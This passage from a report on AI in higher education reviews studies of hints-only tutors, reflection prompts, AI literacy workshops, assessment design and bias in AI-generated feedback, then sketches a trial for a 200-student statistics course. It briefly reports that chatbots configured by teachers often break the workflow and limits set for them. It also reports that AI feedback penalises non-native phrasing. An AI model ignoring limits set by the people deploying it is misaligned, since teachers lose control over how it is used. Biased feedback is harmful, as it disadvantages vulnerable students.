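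Lecturers can also tell a chatbot to give hints and withhold solutions, as in the Turkish school where the restricted tutor avoided the loss in exam scores. But chatbots often break such rules. *EduWild* (2026) reports that in 900 conversations with chatbots configured by teachers, failures to follow the teacher's workflow and limits outnumbered incorrect content. Extra control software cut the failures it targeted by 65.2% per conversation in a study with 200 participants playing learners, but real students may try harder to get the answer. Lecturers could spend an hour before term starts trying to get answers out of their own chatbot.

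### Reflecting or answering first

Some designs make students think before or after they see the AI's answer. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) describes a preregistered online experiment from August 2026 in which people practised fractions and then took a six-question test without AI. One group practised alone, one used an AI assistant, and three used the assistant with feedback on their approach to the work, a reward, or both. The feedback reduced how often people let the AI answer for them. This is useful, but a university should give more weight to the unaided test, because a drop in copying matters little if people learn no more.

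*Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026) found that students practising with a simulation engaged nine times as much with reflection on a single utterance as with reflection on the whole session. In the single-utterance exercise, they compared their own words with the AI's suggestion and tended to combine the two instead of copying the AI's. Nearly half (47%) wanted to choose which utterances to reflect on. Students must engage with reflection to benefit from it, but higher engagement does not by itself show that they learned more.

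Reflection can also irritate students, as the title of *Reflection-Satisfaction Tradeoff* (2025) suggests. The paper's two randomised trials were run in an online master's course at the University of Michigan, with 74 and 102 students enrolled. The researchers varied whether students had to reflect, and whether they did so before or after an AI-generated programming hint. Students could resubmit their work until the deadline, and almost all scored 100% on most assignments, so marks were a poor measure of any benefit to learning.

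Interruptions are a bigger nuisance when people are writing. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) tested a less disruptive approach and found that people relied on an AI less after being told what values it may have. However, lower reliance is an improvement only if the writers mainly rejected poor suggestions.

### Teaching students to question the output

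Short lessons on AI are popular because they are cheap, but the evidence that they work is mixed. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned high-school seniors either to read a text about how ChatGPT works, its limitations and its proper use, or to a control group. The students then solved maths puzzles with ChatGPT's recommendations, half of which were wrong. They adopted 52.1% of the wrong recommendations, and reading the text did not reduce this share. According to a summary on the University of Warwick's website, the text may also have made students reject more correct recommendations.

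A longer, more practical lesson had better results. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) gave French pupils aged 13 to 15 a two-hour workshop where they practised judging prompts and answers. Two days later, the pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, but the pupils didn't know that half of these prompts left out important information.

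| | Workshop (76 pupils) | No workshop (40 pupils) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted an incomplete prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting one | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Final score out of 20, with AI | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The classes' timetables determined who attended the workshop, so the groups may have differed from the start. The researchers also excluded 27 pupils who attended the workshop but missed the test. If those pupils were weaker or less motivated, excluding them made the workshop look more effective. The pupils could use AI throughout the test, so the higher score is not evidence that they learned more science.

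The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Pupils in the workshop practised, while Puppart and Aru's students only read. Noticing that a prompt is incomplete is also a different skill from noticing that an answer is wrong, so a university can't assume that training in one improves the other.

Trainers often measure success by asking people how much they have learned. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), American adults who role-played the training of a language model rated their AI literacy at an average of 55.2, against 51.4 in the control group. Such ratings are a poor test because they predict little about what people will do. Clerc and colleagues found a correlation of 0.01 between pupils' questionnaire answers about AI and their final scores. In research described in Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, people who considered themselves more AI-literate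 overestimated their performance with ChatGPT by more.

General calls for distrust can do harm. TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI* reports that urging people to be sceptical tended to worsen their performance in image-classification experiments. The advice did not come from a chatbot, but constant hedging carries the same risk. Any test of training should therefore count the right answers that students reject as well as the wrong ones they accept. A two-hour workshop for 200 students in groups of 25 takes only 16 hours of teaching, plus preparation.

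### Guidance, rules and assessment

Whole courses are harder to assign at random than chatbots, so most of the evidence on course design comes from surveys. *AI is changing how students learn* (McQuiston, 2025) describes a University of Southern California survey of 1,000 American college students. Most used AI for "executive help", meaning quick answers with little effort. Students whose professors encouraged them to use AI thoughtfully were significantly more likely to use it for "instrumental help", such as clarifying a concept. The encouragement may have caused this difference, but professors who give such advice may also set better assignments, and keen students may be more likely to ask for advice and remember it.

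Stricter rules have no obvious advantage. In the survey by Manikonda and colleagues at Rensselaer, students who thought their instructor discouraged AI reported less positive impact from it than those whose instructor allowed it with limits (a standardised difference of −0.14). They also felt that the course had done less to help them use AI effectively (−0.19). The analysis found no significant link between policy and reported negative impact, but 118 self-selected students are too few to rule out a useful effect.

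How a course assesses students may matter more than its rules. *Trained to stop learning* (Dickinson and Marshall, 2026) presents research by Wonkhe, a British higher-education publication, in which 38% of students admitted submitting work they could not fully explain. Students who knew they would later have to demonstrate their understanding said they used AI to test themselves, find counter-arguments and check their reasoning. Dickinson and Marshall conclude that assessment design is the factor most strongly associated with whether AI supports learning or replaces it.

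This explanation is plausible because a student who expects to discuss an essay has a reason to understand it. But it only partly fits the Middlebury experiment, where students learned from AI without knowing they would be tested later. The Wonkhe findings are self-reported, and students on courses with oral exams may differ from other students in other ways, so the obvious next step is a randomised trial.

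### The MIT committee's evidence and advice

The MIT committee states in its August 2026 report that AI can already produce credible responses to almost any written assignment in the university's undergraduate curriculum, including essays, proofs and code. This is very likely true of current models, but the committee does not report testing it. A department could test it in a week by mixing AI answers with student submissions and having markers grade them without knowing which is which.

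The committee's own evidence is about use and opinion. It held listening sessions, surveyed staff and students (1,632 responses, a 12% response rate), and added questions to a campus survey with about 8,200 respondents. This is enough to show that many people at MIT are worried, but some of the larger claims, such as a drop in study groups, rest on anecdotes. The committee says that students find the guidance on AI confusing, although 75% of undergraduates in the student newspaper's survey thought faculty expectations were clear. Both may be true if rules are clear within each course but differ between courses.

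Its recommendations are therefore the judgement of experienced teachers, not tested remedies:

- **Clear policies.** Every course should choose from a common menu (unrestricted, limited, required or prohibited use) and explain how its choice serves the learning goals. The committee concedes that a complete ban is nearly impossible to enforce outside class.
- **Work done in person.** Students could write early drafts by hand in class, take oral exams or discuss work they did at home. The committee warns against simply giving exams more weight, because a short exam can't test sustained thought and gives students less reason to work on long problems.
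- **Staged feedback.** Regular deadlines and meetings would let instructors comment on a project as it develops and keep work from piling up at the end. A saved version history can add evidence of how the student worked.

The committee advises against relying on AI detectors, which may mistake the work of non-native speakers or neurodivergent students for AI output. A remedy for over-reliance should not introduce bias, so this is a good reason to avoid detectors even if they improve. The alternatives are expensive, and the committee expects them to require more teaching assistants, class time and rooms. It also raises the question of whether to limit class sizes.

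### Reducing bias in feedback

The simplest remedy is to keep irrelevant details about the student out of the prompt. In the audit by Tan and colleagues, adding one sentence about race or disability changed the feedback, so leaving it out avoids that change. This takes little effort, although someone has to find out what information a tool takes from student records.

Removing a label about the student won't remove cues in the writing itself. Suppose an essay gets 7.0 in standard English, and 5.7 with non-native phrasing and the label "English learner". Without the label, the second version gets 5.9. Removing the label closes only 0.2 points of the 1.3-point gap, because the model still penalises the phrasing. Conversations with a chatbot have the same problem, since every message shows how well the student writes English. According to MIT News' *Study: AI chatbots provide less-accurate information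 to vulnerable users* (2026), leading models performed worse for users with lower English proficiency, less formal education or origins outside the US.

Telling the model to be fair is just as easy, but it is not reliable. In Jadhav and colleagues' test, informal essays lost marks despite an instruction to ignore style. Grading the same essays without the instruction would show whether it helped at all. It may be more promising to have the model first put the essay into standard English, then comment on the argument using that version and on the language using the original. The rewriting could add or lose reasoning, so lecturers would have to compare the two versions for a sample of essays.

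Human review is a limited safeguard against biased feedback. In two of the studies described earlier, staff left most suggested comments unedited, and a reviewer who sees one comment can't tell that another student would have received a better one. A fixed requirement, such as at least two comments on the argument of every essay, would give the reviewer something to check. For grades, lecturers can mark a sample themselves and use it to correct the model's scores. In Sunkavalli's test, this prevented most wrongful fails but allowed some wrongful passes. Adding the same number of points to everyone's score would also leave any gap between groups unchanged.

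### Will students just switch to another tool?

Restrictions on one chatbot may drive students to another. ChatGPT's study mode is designed to guide students instead of simply answering, but *Relying on LLMs* (2026) notes that they often switch back to the standard mode. In Bo and colleagues' experiment, most of the 33 students who compared the course tutor with ChatGPT preferred ChatGPT, although the tutor also ran on an OpenAI model.

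A tutoring tool can lose most of its average benefit when students switch to an ordinary chatbot. For example, if a hints-only tutor raises unaided scores by 0.2 SD compared with an ordinary chatbot, but 60% of students use the ordinary chatbot instead, the average gain is 0.08 SD. *Rethinking Scaffolding* (2026) argues that tests of educational chatbots should stop assuming that students will accept the guidance offered. Trials should therefore include students who avoid the tool.

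The objection is a good reason to keep interruptions short and put them where they matter most, but not to give up on them. It also supports changing assessment, because a student who will have to explain an answer has a reason to understand it, whichever chatbot produced it.

### The cost and fairness of supervised work

A ten-minute oral exam for each of 200 students takes more than 33 hours of examiner time, and twice that with two examiners. Speaking under pressure can also disadvantage anxious students and those working in a second language, and timed writing can disadvantage some disabled students. Dickinson and Marshall report that disabled students use AI for cognitive support they say their universities don't provide, so taking AI away may remove help they need.

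An instructor with 200 students could save time by telling them all that they may have to explain their work, then choosing 50 at random, which takes about eight hours. Researchers would need to test whether a one-in-four chance of being chosen motivates students as much as certainty. Extra time, a written alternative or approved assistive software can make the assessment fairer, provided that it still tests what the course is meant to teach. Unsupervised work is also unfair, because it favours students who can pay for better AI or are willing to break the rules.

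### A plan for a course of 200 students

Suppose a first-year statistics course sets weekly problems and short written reports. Its lecturer wants to know whether brief conversations with students about submitted work reduce over-reliance, and whether a new set-up makes the course's feedback tool fairer.

In week 2, all students take a supervised test without AI. In a separate session, they work on ten problems with a chatbot whose replies include two real mistakes collected from a current model. Nobody asks them to look for errors, and they all see the same general notice about AI. The lecturer then randomly assigns 100 students to a five-minute meeting with a teaching assistant after each of four assignments, in which the assistant picks one step of the student's work and asks for an explanation. The other 100 spend the same five minutes asking a teaching assistant about the next topic.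 The meetings take about 67 hours of staff time in total.

In week 8, everyone takes a new test and another chatbot session with different mistakes. The markers don't know who was in which group. The comparison group then gets the conversations for the rest of term.

The lecturer changes the feedback tool's set-up so that it no longer includes student labels and handles argument and language separately. To check the tool, the lecturer runs 200 of last year's reports through both the old and new set-ups. Each report is tested in two versions with the same content, one in standard English and one with non-native phrasing.

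| Measure | What would count as success |
|---|---|
| Supervised test without AI | Conversation group at least 4.5 points out of 100 higher, with a 95% confidence interval above zero |
| Wrong AI answers left in students' work | At least 15 percentage points fewer than in the comparison group |
| Right AI answers used | No more than 5 percentage points fewer |
| Comments on argument from the feedback tool | Average gap between the two versions below 0.25 comments, with no fewer comments on the standard version |

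The lecturer should write down these thresholds before the course starts. The last condition matters because feedback could also become equal by getting worse for everyone.

The first threshold depends on what 200 students can reveal. With 100 per group, the smallest effect that the experiment has an 80% chance of detecting is

detectable effect = √[16 × (1 − r²) ÷ 100]

where r is the correlation between the first and second test. Without a first test, this is 0.40 SD. With a correlation of 0.7, it falls to about 0.29 SD, or just over 4 points if the standard deviation is 15. The experiment can't say much about small groups, however. If 30 of the students are second-language writers, split evenly, the estimated effect on them will have a margin of error of about 8 points either way. The assistants should therefore also ask these students how the conversations went.

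The university should use the unaided test to decide whether to keep the conversations. If students catch more wrong answers but do no better on the test, they have improved at checking but still lack the practice they were missing, and the lecturer should change the assignments. If the conversation group scores 2 points higher, with an interval from −1 to 5, the result is inconclusive. Repeating the trial with next year's 200 students and combining the results would narrow the margin of error from about 3 points to 2.
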